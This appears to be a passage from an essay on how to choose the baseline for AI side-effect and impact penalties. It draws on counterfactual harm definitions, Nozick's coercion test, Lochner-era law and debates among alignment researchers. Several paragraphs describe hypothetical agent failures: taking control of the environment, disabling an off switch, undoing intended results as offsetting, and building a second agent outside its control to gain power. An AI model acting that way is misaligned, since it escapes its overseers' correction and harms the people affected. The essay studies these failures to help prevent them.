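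Some philosophers define harm without comparing outcomes to a baseline. On Elizabeth Harman's non-comparative account, you harm people if you cause them pain, disease, disability, death or something else that is bad in itself. The counterpart in AI would be a penalty for a list of bad states, which needs no baseline, though someone has to write the list. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, object that stealing half of someone's lottery winnings harms them, even though having half a jackpot isn't a bad state. They add that the word "cause" already implies a comparison, because formal theories of causation depend on counterfactuals.

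### Harm relative to a default action

Richens and colleagues turn the counterfactual account into a formula. The agent takes action $a$ in circumstances $x$, and outcome $y$ follows. $U$ measures how good the result is for the person affected, and $\bar{a}$ is a default action. For outcomes that can be listed, the harm is

$$h(a, x, y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar{a}} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\, \max\big(0,\; U(\bar{a}, x, y^*) - U(a, x, y)\big)$$

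where $Y_{\bar{a}}$ is the outcome that the default action would have produced. The formula considers each such outcome, keeps those that would have been better for the person, and weights the loss by how probable the outcome is, given what actually happened.

They illustrate it with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0, because everyone who dies would also have died untreated. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have survived untreated.

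The agent then maximizes $U - \lambda h$, which has the same form as a task reward minus a side-effect penalty. If survival is worth 1 and $\lambda = 1$, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. The default affects the score only through $h$, so it matters only when $\lambda$ is above 0, and changing it can then reverse the choice. Suppose treatment 2 is the hospital's standard care and therefore the default, and the two drugs work independently. Treatment 2 now causes no harm by definition. The harm of treatment 1 is the chance that a patient dies under it but would have lived under treatment 2, which is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. Treatment 1 then scores 0.64 and treatment 2 scores 0.8.

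Richens and colleagues applied the formula to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, using a statistical model that others had fitted to data from randomized trials to predict how much a daily dose reduces a patient's symptoms. The default was a dose of zero, so a patient counted as harmed if the drug left their symptoms worse than no drug would have. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With $\lambda = 100$, the best dose under the formula fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the range, harm rose much faster than effectiveness, and a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the average benefit by only 2%.

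These figures were calculated from a model, and no patient received a dose chosen by the method. Researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug in a trial, so the harm figure depends on the model's assumptions about how individuals differ. Still, the example shows that a penalty on counterfactual losses can change a realistic decision with little loss of benefit.

Richens and colleagues also explain why a simpler penalty on risk can't replace a penalty on harm. In their example, Alice has an investment whose return averages \$100 but varies widely. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return her \$80, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed \$10. An assistant that dislikes variance shrinks or cancels the investment and never makes the \$10 trade, because it treats market swings as if it had caused them, a mistake much like interference.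 An assistant penalized for harm, with leaving the investment alone as the default, never lowers Alice's expected return.

They prove a more general result about objectives that depend only on the circumstances, the action and its outcome, which include ordinary rewards learned from human feedback. Under mild conditions, for any such objective, some change in the environment can make maximizing it cause needless harm, meaning that another action would be less harmful and at least as good for the person. Retraining the agent in the new environment doesn't help. This is a good argument for including a counterfactual comparison, but it holds for any default action, so it doesn't help in choosing one.

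### Harm relative to a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being, $d$, in place of a default action. An event harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- The person's utility in the actual outcome is below $d$.
- The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is "strict" if, in addition, the alternative would not actually have led to something worse.

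Their definition of causation deals with preemption by allowing us to hold some facts fixed. In another case of Bradley's, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him. But the cannonball did not kill him, and if we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death and harmed him.

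The default utility, $d$, helps determine whether an omission counts as harm. If Robin has no claim to the golf clubs, $d$ is his well-being without them, and Batman doesn't harm him by keeping them. If Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs every season, $d$ can be his well-being with them, in which case Batman harms him by keeping them. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about tips. Although the physical events are the same, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

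They also consider a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary vehicle, injuring its driver, Bob. His utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the vehicle. With $d = 1$, the car harmed him. The manufacturer can answer that the harm wasn't strict, because the only alternative was to do nothing and hit the vehicle. Bob can reply that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved safely. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, the harm is strict. The definition shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about what options the car had, but Beckers and colleagues don't claim that it settles the disagreement.

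### Who sets the default

Beckers and colleagues object that, under the rival definition, an agent that takes the default action can never do harm. A doctor who follows clinical guidelines and triggers a rare allergic reaction would be harmless if the guidelines were the default. Richens and colleagues answer that the doctor is harmless only compared with the guidelines, and that anyone who wants to know what the drug did should compare it with no treatment. The same death can therefore have several measures of harm. With the figures for treatments 1 and 2, and survival worth 1, they are:

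| What happened before the patient died | Default action | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor who should have given treatment 1 gave nothing | Treatment 1 | 0.6 |
| A bystander with no duty of care gave nothing | No treatment | 0 |
| A doctor followed guidelines and gave treatment 2 | Treatment 2 | 0 |
| A doctor followed guidelines and gave treatment 2 | No treatment | 0.5 |

The first two rows describe the same inaction and the same death, and differ only in what someone owed the patient.

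Richens and colleagues have their own counterexample, to Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm. An officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried to help, a different sniper would have shot the soldier. The definition lets us hold fixed that this other sniper never fired, so the officer's decision counts as harming a soldier he could not have saved.

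To handle preemption, Richens and colleagues let the user ignore some causal paths, such as the effect of one thief's actions on another's. They admit that the causal structure doesn't determine when to do this. In one of their cases, a thief steals \$1 from Bob, which prevents a second thief from stealing \$2. In another, someone shoots Bob painlessly to spare him death by torture. The two cases have identical causal models, but Richens and colleagues want to count the theft as harm and not the shooting, so they ignore the prevented theft and include the prevented torture.

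Neither team offers a general rule for choosing the default. Richens and colleagues leave it to the practitioner, who also has to choose a comparison when measuring a treatment's effect. Beckers and colleagues write that "reasonable people can disagree" about the default, and regard this flexibility as a strength. It is a strength when people apply the definition case by case, knowing the facts, but a designer has to write the default into the agent before most of its cases have arisen.

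Sometimes the baseline is easy to choose because people were already doing the job before the system was introduced. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies software that helps human experts make predictions. Its baseline is the expert working alone, so the software can do harm only where the expert would have been right without it.

### Nozick's slave

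Existing practice is a much worse guide to the right baseline when the practice is wrong. Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) tries to distinguish threats, which can coerce people, from offers, which normally don't. His test compares the consequences of a proposal with the normal or expected course of events. "Your money or your life" is a threat because the victim would otherwise have kept both. A shopkeeper's price is an offer because the customer would otherwise have had the money but not the goods.

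"Expected" can mean what people predict or what morality requires, and Nozick wanted it to cover both. He describes a slave whose owner beats him every morning. One day the owner promises not to beat him the next day if the slave does a task. The proposal is an offer when compared with the predicted course, because it improves on the beating the slave would otherwise get, but it is a threat when compared with the morally required course, in which nobody beats him.

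Nozick suggests that when the two courses diverge, the test should use the one preferred by the person receiving the proposal. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat. The rule doesn't always select the moral course. A drug dealer who normally sells to an addict for money might one day demand that the addict beat someone up instead. Morality may require no sale at all, but the addict prefers the usual sale, so this proposal is also a threat.

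Shah's suggestion of comparing an agent with what people expected of it has the same ambiguity. If office software has deleted a team's drafts every night for a year, everyone predicts that it will do so tonight. A baseline built from predictions therefore gives no penalty for the deletion, while one built from what the team is entitled to expect does. Under Nozick's rule, a designer would use the second baseline, because the team prefers to keep its drafts. But the designer would need to know what the affected people prefer, and the rule gives no answer where they disagree, as a landlord and his tenants do about the heating.

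A moral baseline also introduces circularity. Someone who argues that a wage bargain is wrong because it is coercive can't use its wrongness to show that it is coercive. Similarly, if the baseline already has to represent how the agent ought to behave, a designer can't use the penalty to avoid working that out.

### The market as a baseline

Judges have also had to choose a baseline when deciding whether a government has taken something from one person to give to another. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a limit of 10 hours a day and 60 hours a week for bakery workers. The Court ruled five to four that the limit violated the liberty of contract, according to Reason's *Lochner and Liberty*.

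*Lochner's Legacy* (Sunstein, 1987) criticized the Court's choice of baseline, whereas critics had long accused the Court of interfering too much with legislatures. According to the summary in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (Bernstein, 2003), Sunstein argued that the judges treated as natural the markets that operated under the common law, the body of rules that courts had developed on property and contract. They therefore used the distribution those markets produced as the baseline for judging state action, so a law looked neutral if it left that distribution alone and partisan if it altered it. But the distribution was itself partly a product of law, because people hold property only where a state defines and enforces it.

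Sunstein illustrates the change of baseline with two decisions on minimum wages for women. In 1923 the Court treated such a law as forcing employers to subsidize their workers. In 1937 it upheld one, and described low wages as a subsidy from the community to employers. Suppose a worker earns \$10 a week, needs \$15 to live, and gets the other \$5 from public relief. The same payments can be described in two ways. If the market wage is the baseline, a law that requires \$15 takes \$5 from the employer, but if a living wage is the baseline, the absence of the law gives the employer \$5 at the public's expense.

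Bernstein disputes Sunstein's account of what moved the judges, and some evidence supports him. In 1917 the same Court upheld a New York law that replaced the common-law rules on workplace accidents with compulsory compensation regardless of fault, and held that nobody has a vested right to keep a rule of law unchanged. Judges who regarded the common law as a natural baseline would have struggled to accept this. Some historians think the Court was mainly protecting particular liberties or opposing laws that favoured one group.

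This is a serious objection to Sunstein's historical account, but it doesn't undermine his point that the market wage is only one possible baseline. Someone can also agree that property is a creation of law and still defend existing holdings because people have made plans that depend on them. A starting-state penalty can be defended in the same way. This defence rests on the value of stable expectations, so it is weaker where the existing arrangement is unjust or few people rely on it.

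Sunstein's argument also applies to what counts as inaction. A state that passes no wage law still enforces contracts and evicts people who can't pay their rent. Similarly, if an AI system already controls the heating in a cold building, its no-op keeps the tenants cold by continuing a policy that somebody chose.

### Compensation and offsetting

The law can require someone to undo a harm without also undoing the good they did, a distinction that side-effect penalties lack. Perry's test for compensation uses the position the victim would have been in without the wrong. This is close to the initial inaction baseline, and it encourages a kind of offsetting that people want. Suppose a surgeon cures an infection and carelessly breaks the patient's tooth. A court may order the surgeon to pay for the tooth, but nobody would want the infection restored. An agent penalized for every departure from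 the world in which it never acted would have a reason to repair the tooth and bring back the infection.

Courts avoid this because compensation concerns a particular person's losses, and that person normally has to bring the claim. A designer can copy the focus on losses by penalizing only losses, but such a penalty can leave an agent free to disable its off switch. A court, by contrast, can still enforce its next order against a surgeon who has paid for a broken tooth.

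## Is the choice of baseline technical or a value judgment?

A court chooses a baseline for a particular purpose, and the judges publish their reasons. Designers of side-effect penalties publish reasons too, but people disagree about whether those reasons are technical or moral. Part of the disagreement comes from running three claims together:

1. Changing the baseline changes what the agent does.
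2. Nobody can justify one baseline over another without a premise about which changes matter.
3. Any baseline is as good as any other.

The gridworld experiments support the first claim. The choice of baseline changed what agents did in the sushi and vase worlds, though not in the box world.

A choice can affect what an agent does without being a value judgment. The learning rate, which controls how far an agent adjusts its estimates after each experience, affects the agent's behaviour, but few people would call it a value judgment. A designer can defend a learning rate by showing that the agent earns more reward with it. The designer can't defend a baseline this way, because the baseline is part of the formula that defines the reward. A good score under a starting-state penalty shows only that the agent is good at keeping things as they were. To prefer one formula to another, the designer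 needs a reason independent of both.

### What happens by default

Adam Shimi raised the issue in the comments on the LessWrong post that Krakovna published as Vika. He wrote that the baseline is what should happen in some of her examples, but what should not happen in others, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. He wondered whether an impact measure should put a value on the baseline, so that the agent loses reward for departing from a good baseline but not from a terrible one. Krakovna replied that the baseline represents what happens by default and serves to filter out effects the agent didn't cause. Shimi still felt a difference between killing someone by not acting and not killing someone by not acting. Krakovna thought this came partly from the word "killing", which implies responsibility, and asked whether his question would remain if he described the event as someone dying while the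 agent does nothing. Turner asked how anyone would know what should happen.

The neutral view is strongest as a claim about measurement. A medical trial can compare treated patients with untreated ones without implying that it is good to go untreated. The untreated group shows what the disease does by itself, so doctors can isolate the effect of the treatment. A default baseline isolates an agent's effects in the same way. Two people who disagree about whether a guest should eat the sushi can still agree that the guest would eat it. If they don't, they can check by watching an evening without the robot. Their moral disagreement then belongs in the task reward and the deviation measure, where it is easier to find.

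This argument shows that the baseline state is a matter of fact once somebody has defined it, but that is true of all three baselines. A camera can record the starting state, and a good enough simulator can produce the other two. Comparison with the starting state shows how the world has changed since the agent started. Of the other two comparisons, one shows what difference the agent has made since then, and the other shows what difference its last action made. All three results can be correct at once, and facts about causation don't determine which of these differences should reduce the agent's reward.

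Krakovna picks the default on the grounds that an agent isn't responsible for a death that would have happened without it. This is a premise about which changes matter, though a modest one that people with very different values could accept, if perhaps not for every agent. Parents who buy a robot to watch a toddler near a pond would hold it responsible for a drowning, even one that would have happened without the robot. They could include rescuing the child in the task reward, as Krakovna would recommend, but leaving the drowning out of the penalty is still a decision about which deaths the penalty should count.

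She gave a better reason on AXRP, where she said that interference has a lot to do with human autonomy. In a note added to the interview, she warned that an agent with an incentive to interfere might try to gain control of its environment, to keep it stable and prevent people from eliminating options. A guest who eats the sushi eliminates an option, but is entitled to do so. This is a good moral argument for preferring the inaction baselines to the starting state. It is weaker when the people affected haven't chosen the default, as with Nozick's slave, who can expect to be beaten in the morning.

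### What each baseline assumes

Turner and colleagues attach an assumption to each baseline. The assumption behind the starting state is that the world already suits the designers' real goal; behind initial inaction, that processes already running will make it suit that goal; and behind stepwise inaction, that such processes keep adjusting the world in response to the agent. Turner explained the last assumption on the AXRP podcast. If the agent does something people dislike, they react, and he hoped the penalty would take their reaction into account. He conceded that the stepwise comparison doesn't distinguish between people correcting the agent and wind blowing through an open door.

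*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* gives three similar reasons why how the world would go without an agent carries information about what people want. People have already improved the world, which supports a starting-state baseline. They will probably go on improving it, which supports an initial inaction baseline. Their preferences also evolved to fit conditions such as the oxygen in the air, which supports leaving some conditions alone even though nobody arranged them.

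These assumptions are partly factual. A designer can find out whether people have tidied a room, or how often they correct an agent's mistakes. But the goal is always somebody's goal. Suppose an agent operates the pumps at a reservoir, and farmers are gradually draining the marsh beside it. The farmers think they are improving the land, and local birdwatchers think the farmers are ruining it. Both groups can agree on every prediction about the marsh and still disagree about whether draining it makes the world better.

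In the same interview, Turner said that comparing with inaction gives the agent a little information about its true goal, because it implies that doing nothing would keep the agent able to pursue that goal. The host, Daniel Filan, asked why doing nothing should work better than some other action, such as moving left. Turner replied that a good no-op keeps the important options open until the designers can give the agent the right goal, though he considered this answer incomplete. Some worlds have no such action. For example, if an agent is moving down a branching tree and has to turn left or right at every fork, each move closes off some branches.

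When the designer can't supply a default policy, Turner's idea was to use whichever policy gives the agent the most power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of randomly chosen goals. A designer could calculate this without consulting anyone, so it is close to a value-free baseline. This policy would lead the agent to avoid pushing a box into a corner. But Turner expected it to fail in the sushi world, where the agent keeps more options by saving the dish, and he would not use it in the real world, where it would amount to accumulating resources. This default is wrong when somebody has a good reason to use an option up, or when the agent shouldn't have the option at all.

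### Acceptable and unacceptable consequences

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, found a similar difficulty in the consequences of a finished task. When an AI cures cancer, patients notice that they feel better and the population rises, which is fine. But the cure could also be a replicating organism that goes on to consume the biosphere. Both kinds of effect follow from the cure, and Yudkowsky called the boundary between "okay" and "bad" changes value-laden. He argued that low impact loses the simplicity that made it attractive if an agent has to detect that boundary.

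He looked for a way to separate acceptable consequences from unacceptable ones without relying on values. One idea was that the agent could treat typical consequences as acceptable. For example, most ways of curing cancer make patients feel better, whereas very few produce a cure that spreads out of control. But if an AI has to shut down a nuclear power plant, its operators want it to prevent any release of radioactivity, even if a typical shutdown releases some.

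Filan proposed two other ways to tell effects that an agent should undo from those it should leave alone. One is to distinguish agents whose actions the AI should respect from mere processes, such as the wind. Deciding whose actions the AI should respect already requires a judgment, as Krakovna's version of the door example shows. In her version, burglars as well as wind might come in through the open door. A burglar is as much an agent as a guest is, but the owner wants the robot to shut the door to keep the burglar out. The other way is to distinguish means from ends. This works better for the door, since opening it is only a means of getting to the shop, but the robot has to know what the owner wants from the trip.

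### Four criteria and their weights

Researchers usually defend a baseline by listing properties that it ought to have. Krakovna's post ends with such a list: the baseline should penalize delayed effects, avoid incentives to interfere and have the Markov property. She also wants to avoid bad offsetting, but relies on the task reward for that. The table shows how each baseline does without help from the task reward. "Sometimes" means that a starting-state penalty may give an agent no reason to break a rescued vase, but does give it a reason to flood a cellar again after draining it.

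| Criterion | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason to interfere | No | Yes | Yes |
| No reason to undo the task's results | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| A reason to prevent harm the agent has set in motion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Markov property | Yes | Only if the state includes the time | Yes |

If the criteria counted equally, the stepwise baseline would be the best choice. Krakovna prefers the initial inaction baseline because she thinks the stepwise baseline's one failure is serious and that designers can deal with the other baseline's two failures by other means. She may well be right, but her preference depends on how she weighs the criteria, which rest on very different kinds of reasons.

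The Markov property is the most purely technical consideration. A designer can defend it without discussing effects on objects or people, because standard learning methods rely on it. But it can conflict with other goals. A designer who chooses the stepwise baseline to keep learning simple, knowing that the robot will have no reason to close the door, has decided that simpler training is more important than preventing damage from the wind.

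Penalizing delayed effects looks almost as neutral, and Krakovna calls it clearly desirable. It is harder to decide how much later effects should count. Rollout values discount later harm, so with $\gamma = 0.99$, damage 100 steps away counts 0.37 times as much as immediate damage, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ it counts about 0.00003 times as much. A designer may choose $\gamma$ because the agent learns well with it, but $\gamma$ also determines how much weight the penalty gives to someone getting hurt later.

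The designer also has to decide what to assume the agent will do in the meantime. Lindner and colleagues point out that an inaction rollout assumes an agent that jumps will do nothing to land safely, so the agent can be penalized for a fall it would have avoided. They suggest predicting what the agent's current policy would do instead. This is a technical improvement that doesn't require a view about which effects matter. Butterfly effects are harder. On AXRP, Krakovna said that she probably wouldn't want an agent to cause them, even if they were beneficial, because people couldn't understand its actions. For example, an agent might serve someone apricots instead of biscuits to influence how that person votes. Her objection doesn't depend on how large or how late the effect is.

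One argument against interference doesn't depend on judging particular effects. An agent that takes the sushi to lower its penalty will take it whether it is fresh or spoiled, because the penalty gives it a reason to intervene but no reason to choose interventions that help. If people mostly arrange their affairs sensibly, such interventions will mostly do harm. The argument still assumes that the default is usually good, but this is a modest assumption that holds in most homes and offices.

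The offsetting criterion depends most on what people want. Krakovna distinguishes good from bad offsetting by whether the effect is part of the task's objective, and only the people who set the task can say whether it is. Moving the problem to the task reward is sensible, but the case for the initial inaction baseline then depends on someone having already written down what those people want.

### Fixing the purpose first

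Even so, once a design's purpose is fixed, choosing the baseline is often an engineering decision. A bridge also serves values, but people don't usually treat the thickness of its cables as a moral question. If a hotel wants a robot to leave an empty room as it found it, a starting-state baseline is enough. If an office wants to know what a scheduling agent changed on a day when everyone was moving meetings, it should compare what happened with what would have happened without the agent.

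These cases refute the third claim, that any baseline is as good as any other. For the office, a starting-state baseline is a bad choice because it attributes everybody's changes to the agent. People with different values can also agree that a baseline is bad. A baseline in which the car has crashed protects neither the passengers nor the upholstery, so it is bad whichever the owner cares about more. The choice needs a premise about what matters, but it isn't arbitrary, since some premises are widely shared and others depend on facts that a designer can check.

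The purpose has to be more specific than "avoid side effects", however, because deciding what counts as a side effect is the problem. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tried to derive a penalty from a more precise purpose, keeping later tasks possible. Breaking a vase, for example, prevents anyone from using it to hold flowers at a later dinner party.

On its own, though, the purpose of preserving future tasks gives the agent a reason to take the sushi from the guest, so Krakovna and colleagues added the reference agent that follows the baseline policy. This gives the derivation a second purpose, letting events take their course. The two purposes conflict over the sushi, and Krakovna and colleagues gave priority to the second. Most people would probably agree with that choice for the sushi but want the opposite priority for a fire.

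The baselines agreed in two of the five worlds in which Turner and colleagues tested their agents, those with the crate and the pacing person. This is weak evidence that they often agree elsewhere and that the choice therefore rarely matters, because Turner and colleagues used each world to test for one particular fault. The baselines tend to agree about damage that the agent does directly to something that would otherwise stay the same. They disagree when other people are changing things too, when the agent's work has lasting results, or when someone is about to switch the agent off. People are also likely to disagree about what the agent should do in those situations.

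### Does preventing a catastrophe need fewer values?

Shah doubts that an impact measure can be objective (independent of human values), prevent any catastrophe, and still let the AI do useful work. Any two of these are easy to combine. For example, if a task is worth at most 1 and every action other than the no-op brings a penalty of 2, the agent does nothing. That penalty is objective, and it is safe where doing nothing is harmless, but it makes the agent useless.

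Shah used AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, to show why the third aim brings in values. If people had cared above all about never losing to a machine, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. He asked how a measure could permit AlphaGo without including some information about what people value. Turner answered that real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals, whereas people who lose at Go can still switch the program off. On this view, the measure doesn't need information about what people value as long as they can recover from whatever the agent does.

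In *Reframing Impact*, a series of posts, Turner went further and claimed that an impact measure might stop a powerful agent with an imperfect objective from ruining things, without assuming anything about that objective. *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, a response to the series, is sceptical of this use. But Turner's weaker point is convincing, because deciding whether an agent may swap a green vase for a red one requires knowing a particular person's taste, while almost everyone would object to losing control of the electricity supply.

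*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* makes it possible to say how much information about preferences is involved. It compares an agent's performance $V$ with two other values, both calculated from the designer's preferences. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is how well things go if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is how well they go if the world follows a very simple course that has nothing to do with those preferences, such as a random arrangement of everything. Performance is catastrophic to degree $\eta$, a number between 0 and 1, if

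$$V \leq \eta V^{\perp} + (1 - \eta) V^{\emptyset}$$

In the paper's gridworld, the designer likes one square and dislikes another, and by default people gradually move the state towards the one the designer likes. With the paper's settings, $V^{\emptyset}$ is about 7.8 and $V^{\perp}$ is 0. An agent that reduces the value to 7.7 has done harm, but the degree of catastrophe is only about 0.01, comparable to breaking a vase. An agent that reduces it to 3.9 has destroyed half the value of the existing arrangement and people's future work.

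Every term in the formula depends on preferences, but their details may hardly matter. The paper illustrates this with Minecraft, a computer game where players build cities out of blocks. A random arrangement of a billion blocks will almost certainly contain no city that anyone would want, whatever style of building they prefer. So Turner is largely right that preventing catastrophes requires less information about values than protecting vases does, though it still requires some.

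Naiff and Goel give an example of what can happen when an impact measure involves no value judgments. Suppose an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that within a billion years this will move the planets far from where they would have been. If impact means the amount of mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth adds almost nothing to the total. Attainable utility avoids this mistake because it measures what the agent can do, but Naiff and Goel describe a loophole in it too. An agent penalized for gaining power could build a second agent outside its control and let that one gain the power.

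Needing fewer values doesn't remove the choice of baseline either. All three baselines count an agent wrecking the power grid as a large change, but they disagree about a disaster that is already on its way. If an asteroid is going to hit the Earth, the starting-state baseline gives an agent a reason to deflect it. Under the initial inaction baseline, a measure that counts every change treats deflecting the asteroid as an enormous impact. Under the 2026 definition, an agent that stands by does no worse than the baseline value, so its performance isn't detrimental. Designers who only want to stop their own AI from causing a catastrophe can accept that, but it would be a strange result for an agent whose job was to look out for asteroids.

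### Values in measurement

Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem in measuring well-being. Alexandrova, in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, calls a generalization a "mixed claim" if it is about something whose definition relies on a normative standard. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is an example. Researchers can test it with data, but first someone has to decide what it means for a life to go well. She argues that science should develop principles for using mixed claims rather than try to eliminate them.

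"This agent had a low impact" is a mixed claim too. The formula for calculating impact includes a decision about which differences count. Two evaluators who use the same formula will get the same number, and they can calculate it to several decimal places, but more precise calculation doesn't test that decision.

*Value-Added Science* contrasts mixed claims with inductive risk, a more familiar way for values to enter science. Inductive risk concerns how much evidence a scientist should require before accepting a hypothesis, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. The penalty's weight raises a question of that kind. Turner and colleagues say that, loosely speaking, the weight expresses how far the designers believe the task reward might be wrong, and a designer would also want to consider what a wrong reward could lead to. The baseline helps define the quantity that the weight multiplies,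 so a designer who is extremely cautious about the weight can still penalize the wrong thing.

In *Is Well-being a Number?*, Alexandrova objects that psychometricians, who design questionnaires for measuring well-being, try to turn a philosophical problem into a technical one and so hide the value judgments involved. Her objection also fits some of the literature on side effects. *Can the science of well-being be value free?* proposes making these judgments openly, involving the relevant parties and paying attention to conflicts between values. On this account, a measure can be objective without being free of values, provided that people can justify the judgments in public.

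### Is the judgment hidden?

The main papers are open about the choice of baseline, so it would be unfair to accuse the researchers of concealing a value judgment. Krakovna and colleagues presented the baseline as a separate design choice and showed how agents misbehaved under two of the options. Turner and colleagues stated the assumption behind each baseline. Krakovna later changed her mind publicly and explained why. In 2021 she said the choice was still very much an open question and might have no elegant answer.

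The judgment becomes harder to see when other researchers reuse a baseline along with the reasons for it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* adopts the stepwise baseline because that baseline avoids penalizing the effects of one action several times. But repeated penalties are a fault only when people want to keep the effect, such as a rescued vase. If an agent takes someone's bicycle, it seems right to go on penalizing the agent every day until it gives the bicycle back. The reason sounds technical, but it depends on a judgment about the effect, which the short statement of the reason leaves out.

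*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* is more explicit, because it requires a contract. The contract has to specify the no-op and list the parts of the outside world that count, such as financial ledgers, databases and messages to third parties. It also has to set limits on time and cost, and a change doesn't count if the agent alone can reverse it within those limits. Anyone who reads the contract can see these decisions and object to them. But the people who receive an agent's messages may have no say in it, so the contract meets Alexandrova's condition of openness more easily than her condition of including the relevant parties.

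Evaluators could also make the choice visible by reporting results under several baselines. Suppose an agent manages a shared office calendar for a day. It changes eight entries and later restores two of them, while colleagues change 24 others, as they would have done without it. If each changed entry counts as 1, the report would read:

| Baseline | Total change | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
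| Starting state | 30 | The agent's six remaining changes and the colleagues' 24 |
| Initial inaction | 6 | The agent's six remaining changes |
| Stepwise inaction, added up over the day | 10 | The agent's eight changes and two restorations |

Reporting only the 30 would make the agent look disruptive, and reporting only the 6 would leave out the changes it made and later reversed. Those temporary changes may have been harmless, or they may have caused two people to miss a meeting. With all three figures, a reader can see that other people made most of the day's changes and that the agent reversed some of its own. If five of the colleagues' changes were reactions to the agent's, the second figure would rise to 11, and the office would have to decide whether to hold the agent responsible for them.

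The same method would help before deployment. Lindner and colleagues recommend that designers test different baselines, measures and weights in environments that increasingly resemble the real one, looking for weaknesses each time. A designer could train one agent under each baseline and score all of them under all three. If an agent trained with the stepwise penalty left doors open, it would score badly under the initial inaction baseline, and the designer would know which behaviour to look at. If every agent did about equally well under every baseline, the designer could pick the one that is easiest to compute. If the scores differed, the designer could show the behaviours to the people who will live or work with the agent. They could say which one they want without knowing what a baseline is.
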